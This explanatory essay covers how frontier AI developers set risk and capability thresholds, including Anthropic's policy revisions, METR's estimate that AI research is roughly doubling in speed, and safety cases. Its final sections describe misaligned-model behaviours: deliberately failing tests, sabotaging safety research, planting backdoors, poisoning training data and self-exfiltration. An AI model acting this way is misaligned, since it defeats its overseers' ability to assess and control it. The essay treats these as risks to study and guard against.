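Such rules work less well when the cautious option is itself expensive or dangerous. A rule against any internal use of a plausibly dangerous model would also stop researchers from using it to develop better safeguards. These rules also need a minimum probability for a danger to count as plausible. Someone who would act on a one-in-1,000 danger but ignore a one-in-a-million danger is using a numerical threshold, even if they haven't stated it.

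### Who bears the harm and who sets the costs

The expected-loss rule adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. A release might pass because it saves millions of subscribers an hour a week, even though it could help an attacker shut down a hospital whose patients never agreed to the risk.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) describes how other industries take bystanders into account. Regulators may consult the public, or set stricter limits near schools and hospitals. Many also cap each person's risk of death from an activity, often at one in a million per year, so large benefits to customers can't excuse an unlimited risk to one bystander.

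A cap on each person's risk is not enough for a technology that exposes everyone. An annual risk of death of one in a million, applied to 8 billion people, would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year. Regulators therefore often set separate limits for events that kill many people at once. None of these measures amounts to consent, which a developer could hardly get from everyone its model might affect.

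A related worry is that developers choose which costs to count. Suppose an unsafe release would do $10 billion of harm and a needless delay would cost $100 million, all paid by the developer. Society's loss ratio is then 100. If the developer expects to pay for only 5% of the harm, its private loss ratio is 5. It would then release a model without testing it if it initially thought there was a 10% chance the model was unsafe.

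Competition can make this worse. In a model of a race to build artificial general intelligence, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if a catastrophe would hurt all companies equally, its cost has no effect on when they deploy. Each company compares going first with going second, and it would suffer the catastrophe either way. Liability that fell mainly on the company responsible would change this result.

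Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. Reviewers could still use the expected-loss rule, but someone other than the developer would set the loss values.

### Fixed limits in aviation and nuclear power

Some regulators specify the acceptable risk directly. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, British regulators usually require the risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning reduced until further reductions would cost grossly more than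 they are worth.

Fixed limits still require weighing costs and benefits, but at an earlier stage. As Koessler and colleagues explain, a regulator should consider benefits when it sets the limit, even if companies can't cite them later to excuse a breach. This makes the limits somewhat rigid, since a model that could save many lives may face the same limit as one that writes advertisements.

The limit can depend on the severity of the harm. The Dutch nuclear regulator allows a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, one in 10 million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely, so the rule is stricter about large accidents than a limit on expected deaths would be.

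AI regulators could not just copy an existing risk limit, because limits vary widely between industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable yearly probabilities from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The total risk allowed also depends on whether a limit covers one hazard or several combined. American space-launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI developer that met the same limit separately for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control could likewise have a total risk about three times that limit.

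It is also much harder to check whether an AI model meets a limit. Nuclear engineers break a possible accident down into failures of particular parts, estimate the probability of each failure and combine the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works when engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a system could fail. General-purpose AI systems have too many uses for engineers to do this, and the harm they do also depends on how attackers and defenders behave.

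### Numerical limits for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues proposed that regulators set an acceptable likelihood for each severity of harm. Developers would then work out how a model's abilities could lead to that harm, estimate the likelihood, and use the results to decide which abilities require safeguards. Because the estimates are unreliable, the researchers wanted them to inform release decisions but not determine them. They also expected companies to be tempted to produce low estimates. One of their remedies is to ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to influence the overall estimate.

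Developers have mostly adopted thresholds without attaching probabilities of harm to them. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues found that most thresholds were still qualitative or described capabilities, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on stating its risk tolerance in fully quantitative terms. The framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it gave no acceptable probability. Another framework set numerical limits, including one that required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Such a limit applies to a model's behaviour on a test and could correspond to almost any level of real-world harm.

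California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also put numbers on severity, defining catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Anterola and colleagues note that the Californian law penalises developers for breaching their own frameworks rather than a limit common to all companies. The EU Code requires developers to add a safety margin to their own criteria to allow for weak elicitation and for safeguards that attackers bypass. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often lack this margin.

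Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common limits. They calculated, using $1 billion of additional harm a year as a reference point, that a developer of a model like Mythos Preview would have to cut attackers' exposure to it to about 1.5% of the level under public access. They based their proposed cyber threshold on capability instead of this figure. The threshold applies when a model can complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish. This was sensible, because two methods of estimating the chance that such an attack succeeds had given them 60% and 8.4%. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to defend any number.

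Other researchers are working on the estimates themselves. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain events depend on one another and update all the probabilities when evidence about one event arrives. In an alternative method described by Jackson and colleagues, researchers ask experts about each step of a scenario, then run many simulations to get a range for the total harm. Both methods are hard to apply when factors vary together, because even ten factors form 45 pairs and there is little data on how most of them are related.

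The AI Futures Project has proposed a much looser limit than those in aviation or nuclear power. According to Gan, its example is a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month, with third-party assessors judging whether a company meets it. A company that stayed at the cap for a year would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe. With five such companies and independent risks, the chance would be about 45%. Such a cap makes sense only if the alternative is worse, such as the 75% risk in the group's full-speed scenario, or a rival that overtakes a cautious leader within about a year. A regulator that could slow every company at once would probably want a far lower cap. Enforcing either cap would require assessors who can tell a monthly risk of 1% from one of 5%, and no existing method can do that reliably.

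## Capability thresholds and the burden of proof

Nobody can reliably measure a monthly risk of catastrophe, so most developers tie their commitments to something they can test more directly. They name an ability that would make a model dangerous and promise stronger safeguards once a model has it. The developer weighed the benefits and drawbacks when it wrote the policy, so the question at release is the simpler one of whether the model has the ability. When tests give no clear answer, the outcome depends on whether the developer must show that the model lacks the ability or someone else must show that the model has it.

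### How a threshold leads to action

Anthropic wrote one of the first such policies in September 2023. In a post about a later rewrite, Anthropic (2026) describes the original as a set of if-then commitments to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model's abilities passed a certain level. The company called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It set detailed requirements for ASL-2 and ASL-3 but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

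A developer that waits until a model reaches the threshold to start building safeguards may not have them ready in time. Suppose the threshold is completing 50% of a set of expert tasks, each new model scores 15 points higher than the last, and safeguards take as long to build as the next model. The developer should start building them when a model scores 35%. If the measured score could easily be 10 points too low, it should start at 25%, which adds a 10-point margin for error. A test that triggers action at a score below the threshold is an early-warning test.

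Anthropic's first policy set its margin in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency. A model that showed no warning signs was supposed to stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase. Anthropic (2026) admits in the policy's change log that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin. It couldn't confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. In October 2024, it thought this posed little risk while abilities improved smoothly. But a sudden jump, like the one Claude Mythos Preview made in April 2026, could use up a margin based on a smooth trend.

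### Two rules for unclear evidence

A developer can wait to add safeguards until tests show that a model is over the threshold, or it can add them unless tests rule that out. With the 50% threshold and about 70 independent tasks, the standard error of a score near the threshold is about 6 points, so a developer that wants roughly 95% confidence needs a margin of 10 points. It would add safeguards at scores above 60% under the first rule and above 40% under the second.

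| Model's true score | Over the threshold? | Chance of acting if danger must be shown | Chance of acting unless danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 45% | No | 0.6% | 80% |
| 55% | Yes | 20% | 99.4% |
| 70% | Yes | 95% | over 99.9% |

For models far from the threshold, the choice of rule makes little difference. Suppose that 100 models are close to it: 20 dangerous ones with a true score of 55% and 80 safe ones with a true score of 45%. A developer that waits for proof of danger leaves 16 dangerous models without the extra safeguards and almost never adds them to a safe one. A developer that acts unless it can rule out danger almost never misses a dangerous model, but it adds unnecessary safeguards to 64 safe ones. Precaution is the better rule here if missing a dangerous model is more than four times as bad as adding safeguards to a safe one. The ratio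 will often be much higher, because adding a classifier usually costs far less than withholding a model.

The rules also create different incentives. With a quarter as many tasks, the margin doubles to 20 points. A developer that waits for proof would then act only on scores above 70%, so it could avoid some safeguards by testing less. A developer that has to rule out the danger would act on any score above 30%, which gives it a reason to test more thoroughly.

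But more tasks reduce only statistical error. If testers don't know whether they have gotten a model to show its full ability, or whether the tasks resemble a real attack, a thousand tasks may leave them as unsure as seventy would. A precautionary rule can then apply to every new model for years, and outsiders can't tell from the safeguards alone which models are dangerous.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

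On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had applied them to a model. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached this threshold but could not clearly rule it out, though it had done so for every earlier model. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under ASL-2.

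The Opus 4 system card describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Sonnet 4 42%, and those with Opus 4 63%, with margins of error of 11 to 13 points. The difference between Opus 4 and the internet alone is too large to be due to chance. It remained unclear whether a better plan on paper would bring anyone much closer to a working weapon.

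The later laboratory trial with novices weakly suggests that this may have been a false alarm, but Anthropic had to decide months before the results were available. If it was a false alarm, it also did little harm. Anthropic says it implemented the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, and it still released the model to the public.

OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. It treated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a system reached this threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known type of severe biological threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and was acting as a precaution.

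OpenAI had some reason to expect the threshold to be near. In February 2025, it wrote in the system card for deep research, an earlier tool that compiles reports from the web, that several biology tests indicated its models were on the cusp of giving novices such help. A system that could also act on what it found was unlikely to be much weaker. Because of the High rating, OpenAI applied safeguards such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and constantly monitoring its use.

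In both cases, uncertainty led to more protection. But the decisions don't show how a developer would behave if the required safeguards were very expensive, or if no one knew how to build them.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to make an affirmative case that each new model was far enough from the next capability threshold. If it couldn't, it had to proceed as though the model had reached the threshold. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

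Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had mitigated the risk of a model pursuing misaligned goals. The company had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it produced one for Opus 4.6 without settling whether the model had crossed the threshold. This was sensible because the report was useful either way, and the effort of writing it was small compared with the harm a wrong decision could cause.

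Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3. The new version calls for "a strong argument" that a risk is under control, without specifying the controls for each level in advance. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

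Anthropic said its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

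Anthropic had hoped that crossing a capability threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. Uncertainty about whether a model had crossed one was reason enough for Anthropic to add safeguards to its own models, but it was a weak argument for asking everyone else to do the same. According to Anthropic, governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

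The safeguards for higher levels were another problem. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND judged that security strong enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. Instead, the company changed the policy before reaching those levels.

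Whether precaution is workable depends largely on what a false alarm requires of the developer. A developer can tolerate many false alarms if each one only means running another classifier, but if a false alarm means stopping work until governments help build a new kind of security, the developer has a strong motive to deny that a model has reached the threshold. It may be better to admit this than to keep a written promise that nobody expects to fulfil.

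But the change also makes the policy harder to enforce. An outsider can check whether a company has installed a listed control, whereas people can disagree indefinitely about whether an argument is strong, and the company usually judges first. A fixed list can also force a company to act when acting is inconvenient. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop better classifiers. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it, but this leaves the decision to the company.

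### What it means to double AI progress

A hard case soon arose under the new policy, involving Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The threshold concerns AI that dramatically accelerates the development of better AI, because safeguards and outside oversight might then fail to keep up. Version 3.0 described this acceleration as compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

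Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate at which AI capabilities improve. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. It said this didn't significantly change the policy, but the two readings can give very different results. On the productivity reading, Anthropic's staff survey, in which the average answer was about a fourfold increase, would have put the company well over the threshold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which doubts that the speed-up was so large, estimates that making researchers work four times as fast would speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.75.

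Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of progress to the speed-up in labour it would require:

1. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If each normally supplies half of the progress and only algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress must triple to double the total. If algorithms supply two-thirds, it must rise 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.
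2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Speeding it up two- to threefold therefore requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

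Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up from internal models, which is close to this estimate. The agreement is only weak support for it, because self-reports of productivity are often too high and the estimate depends on a rough model. But the calculation shows why a threshold set at a doubling of capabilities is much more demanding than it may sound.

By early November 2026, Anthropic had revised version 3 at least four times. According to Cotra's summary, the revision that took effect in July set two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and it must be plausible that the acceleration comes from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Plausibility is easier to establish than causation, so the revision moved part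 of the burden of proof towards precaution.

### Anthropic's estimates and METR's

In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR also prepared an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise the report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, again reached a reassuring conclusion. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the report said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into the company's production software, and that AI was speeding up research significantly, though not yet doubling its pace. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company was less confident than before that the risk was low, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

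Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version of the report. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

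Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study METR then ran itself, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

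The main public measurement uses Anthropic's index of general capability, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the company's best scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap could arise because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Only the first explanation would be a reason to lower the estimate of 1.9.

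The choice of models also affects the conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace. That explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included.

| Source of estimate | Factor by which progress sped up | Range |
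|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, as Mowshowitz reports it | at least 1.5 | not stated |
| Claude Haiku system card, as Mowshowitz reports it | about 1.7 | not stated |
| A leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 | not stated |
| METR, Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR, all developers' models on the index | 1.4 | not stated |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 |

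METR's overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR described it as highly uncertain. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can't see it, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. If so, the result is a little more credible, because the evidence shifted the team's view.

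METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast, 80% of the increase means that AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. The threshold would then not yet be crossed under a policy that required AI alone to double the rate of progress. Under the July wording, it would be enough that the rate had doubled and AI was a plausible cause.

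The baseline matters just as much. The policy compares current progress with a time when AI wasn't contributing much, whereas METR's baseline runs to October 2025. If AI had already sped up work in that period by 10%, a measured factor of 1.9 would be about 2.1 against a baseline without AI. If the fastest sustained progress before AI was 10% quicker than METR's baseline, the factor would be about 1.7. Both assumptions seem possible, and they lead to different answers about the threshold.

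In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early-warning threshold should be set so that models reach it while the risk is still low, when there is time to act on the warning. Low risk is therefore a poor reason to deny that the threshold has been crossed.

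Anthropic's public position was also changing. In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said the model's contribution to faster research was in line with current trends, which is reassuring only if the trend isn't leading to the threshold. In early November, according to Cotra, the company wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that the company did not immediately comment on METR's findings.

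### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

On November 9, four days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic released its next model. Fable is again open to everyone and Mythos only to approved organisations (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic decided that the model did not trigger the threshold for automated research.

The system card included a separate assessment by METR, dated September 23, before METR had finished its longer study. METR (2026) found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on a task about training a small language model faster and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. That judgment is relevant to the overall risk, but it doesn't settle whether the company had crossed the threshold, because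 AI could double the pace of progress long before it could do all the research without people.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted Anthropic's judgement on biology but objected strongly to this one, saying that readers were being "gaslit". Days earlier, METR had estimated that research at Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast, and potentially up to 3 times. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's judgements about whether a slightly better model crosses a threshold are based on "vibes", though they usually lead to good decisions.

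The biology judgement shows that such decisions can be reasonable but hard to check. In a planning exercise with Mythos 5.2, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which supports Anthropic's view that the model was still below the threshold for novel weapons. But graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and without an answer, nobody can tell in advance which result would change Anthropic's mind.

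On automated research, Anthropic could reply that the best public estimate was still below a factor of 2, that including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4, and that some of the early acceleration had other causes. These are good reasons to doubt Cotra's conclusion that the company had definitely crossed the threshold, but much weaker reasons to treat the threshold as uncrossed, because Anthropic itself had written that exceeding a factor of 2 was plausible.

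In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for biological weapons. In November 2026, it couldn't rule out that its threshold for automated research had been crossed, but it declined to treat that threshold as crossed. Mowshowitz's objection is therefore strong even if the true factor was 1.8. A company can have good reasons for using different burdens of proof for the two risks, but it should state them before it sees the results.

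### Acting when the uncertainty spans the threshold

When an estimate runs from well below a threshold to well above it, the threshold alone can't determine the decision. Suppose reviewers use METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough guide and represent their beliefs as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the true factor is above 2 is then about 40%. A company that requires proof that the threshold has been crossed would not act, and neither would one that acts only when crossing is more likely than not. A company that acts unless it can rule out crossing would act.

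Reviewers can use the loss ratio to choose between these rules. A 40% probability that the company has crossed the threshold means odds of 2 to 3, so acting is justified if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Asking an outside group to examine the risk report would easily meet that test, but stopping all research might not. The developer can therefore match its actions to the probability, starting with less disruptive, reversible ones when crossing becomes plausible and reserving more disruptive ones for stronger evidence.

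In practice, this would mean replacing one threshold with at least two. For example, a company could publish its full estimate and strengthen monitoring once it put the chance that progress had doubled at 10%, and limit internal use of its strongest models once that chance reached 50%. People would still argue about whether the chance was 9% or 11%, but a mistake near the lower threshold would matter less than a mistake about a single threshold that triggered every consequence.

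Waiting for better evidence is often a poor option because the models keep improving. A rate of progress is also an average over some period, so it lags behind changes. If progress ran at its old rate for six months and then at double that rate for six months, the yearly average would be only 1.5 times the old rate. A company that waited for the yearly average to reach twice the old rate would recognise the doubling a full year after it began, or later if it also waited for the lower end of the confidence interval to pass that level. The words "observe or expect" in the July policy allow Anthropic to act earlier, but only if it is willing to rely on a forecast.

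### When thresholds change as models approach them

Anthropic has changed its thresholds and safeguards many times, sometimes shortly before the changes would have mattered. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, it narrowed the range of attackers covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the danger more closely, and in July it again revised its threshold for automated research.

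Developers need to be able to revise thresholds, or they would eventually be committed to measuring the wrong thing. They write thresholds before they know what the models will be like, and early versions are often vague or aimed at the wrong ability. In March 2025, for instance, Anthropic split its threshold for automated research into one for doing the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically accelerating progress. A model could gain the first ability without the second, and the two might need different safeguards.

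A developer learns where a threshold is badly drawn at about the same time as it learns that its model is close to it, so an honest correction can look identical to a convenient one. Specifying that progress, not productivity, had to double was arguably the better reading of the original words, which described AI progress. But it also let the company say it hadn't reached the threshold, when its own staff survey would have put it well past a doubling of productivity.

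The direction of a change is some evidence of its motive. If a company revises ten thresholds and every revision makes the next release easier, readers should suspect the process even if each revision has a plausible explanation. Anthropic's record is more mixed. The narrower security standard reduced its obligations, but the research threshold became easier to trigger because it required only that AI be a plausible cause of faster progress.

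A developer could also apply both the old and the new definition to the first model it assesses after changing a threshold, and publish both results. If the model falls below both thresholds, the revision hasn't affected the decision. If it crosses only the old one, the developer has to justify the revision to readers who know what it allowed. Delaying each change until the following model would be stricter, though it could keep a bad definition in force for months. Both practices are easier to adopt than most remedies for an uncertain threshold because neither requires better tests.

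## How a safety case joins evidence to a claim of safety

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has called for a strong argument that a risk is under control, instead of a fixed list of safeguards. Engineers in other dangerous industries make such arguments in safety cases. A company explains why its system is safe enough for a particular use, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the explanation convinces them.

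Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts. In energy and transport, companies had usually demonstrated safety by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules didn't push companies to examine their systems as a whole. Safety cases emerged in response and later spread to defence and aerospace, according to Buhl and colleagues. Aircraft engineers still test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but that test supports only one step of an argument that starts with the design.

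### The parts of a case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In 2024, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute proposed a template that applies this structure to hacking. Its top claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This is supported by two sub-claims, that the model gives attackers no uplift in conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. The table illustrates the other parts with invented details.

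| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | The public uses the model through an API for one year |
| Top claim | In that setting, the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk |
| Sub-claims | No uplift in conventional attacks; no novel attacks |
| Argument | Conventional attacks need a working exploit, and a model that can't write one for these 40 targets is unlikely to write one for a real network |
| Evidence | No successes in 400 attempts, with good tools and no refusal training |
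| Assumption | Users won't find much better tools than the testers had |
| Defeater | The model recognised the test and deliberately failed |

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step of the argument. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, as a successful break-in would. Others are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If the model failed on purpose, its 400 failures are not good evidence of what it can do. A safety case should list the known defeaters and answer each one, for example by training the model on similar tasks and testing it again.

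People can easily leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues complain that the template puts evidence directly beneath the claim about novel attacks, without reasoning to connect them. Reasoning is especially necessary there, because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of. A developer might argue that inventing an attack requires every skill needed for a known attack, and that the model lacks one of those skills. A reviewer could reply that a model might spot a new kind of flaw without being good at exploiting old ones. If the developer offers only a list of scores, the reviewer has no reasoning to challenge.

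The top claim also has to be about an outcome. "We used the best available tests" describes a process. "The model is below every threshold in our framework" is closer, but the developer still has to explain why models below those thresholds are safe enough.

A safety case also holds only within limits. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for further training with about a tenth of the original computing power. Beyond that, the developer needs a new case.

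### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

In an inability argument, like the one in the cyber template, the developer claims that a model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. To support this, the developer needs capability evaluations with strong elicitation, and good reason to think that the tasks represent the threat.

Once a model has a dangerous ability, Buhl and colleagues expect developers to argue instead that safeguards prevent the harm or that the model won't use the ability to cause it. The evidence for safeguards is how well they withstand skilled attackers or a model trying to bypass them, and how quickly the developer would notice a failure. To argue that a model can be trusted, the developer needs evidence about how it trained the model and how the model behaves when it detects a chance to misbehave unnoticed. A hacking benchmark provides almost no evidence of trustworthiness,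 because an untrustworthy model can also be bad at hacking.

As a model's abilities grow, the developer has to defend harder claims. For Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic still used an inability argument for new biological weapons but relied on safeguards for known ones. For a model that writes code inside the company, safeguards become less reassuring as the model gets better at evading them, so more of the case depends on trust in the model. Trust is harder to establish than inability or the strength of safeguards, because a deceptive model would try to produce the same test results as an honest one.

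### Anthropic's misalignment argument

Anthropic used all three kinds of argument in the misalignment section of its August 2026 Risk Report. The section covers the models the company had on July 15, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. The worry is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could, on its own initiative, tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways:

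1. holding back effort across safety research
2. sabotaging particular pieces of safety research
3. planting backdoors in code to help future misaligned models
4. poisoning the training data of future models
5. copying itself out of the company and operating independently
6. running unauthorised inside the company for a long time
7. undermining research at other leading AI developers
8. undermining decisions in major governments

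Anthropic defines misalignment as any computation in the model that could affect its output and that a reasonable person with full understanding would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution. The definition excludes honest mistakes. Misalignment is "severe" if it could contribute to one of the pathways. It is "pervasive" if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it occurs only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. It is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists.

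These definitions allow Anthropic to split the expected harm into parts:

total = harm through the eight pathways + harm through other pathways + harm from misalignment that someone engineered

The harm through the eight pathways is itself the sum of harm from known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. For each of these,

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

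Eight claims then support the conclusion that the total is low:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on.
2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
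6. It is somewhat likely that Anthropic would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The eight pathways cover the threat well enough.
8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Claims 2 to 6 supply the factors in the products:

| Type of misalignment | Chance it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
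| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when multiplied by the harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that these splits are true by definition and doubts that anyone can measure the factors. The splits are still useful because they help a reader see how much each claim has to support. In the middle row, for instance, Anthropic doesn't estimate the harm and is only mildly confident of preventing it, so the argument depends almost entirely on Claim 3.

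### How well the evidence supports the claims

Anthropic gives four reasons for Claim 3. Three also supported its February prior for Opus 4.6: the record of earlier models, the training process, and experiments with deliberately misaligned models. The fourth is that the alignment assessment found no such misalignment. Anthropic thinks two of these reasons make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely", and concludes from all four together that it is "very unlikely". Combining them this way is reasonable if each reason could be wrong without the others being wrong too.

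In April, Anthropic gave the argument from earlier models less weight for Mythos Preview because that model was so much more capable than Opus 4.6, Transformer reported in *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. By August, Anthropic could compare Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview, which was much closer to it in ability. That made the comparison more informative, although Mythos Preview had been in use for only a few months.

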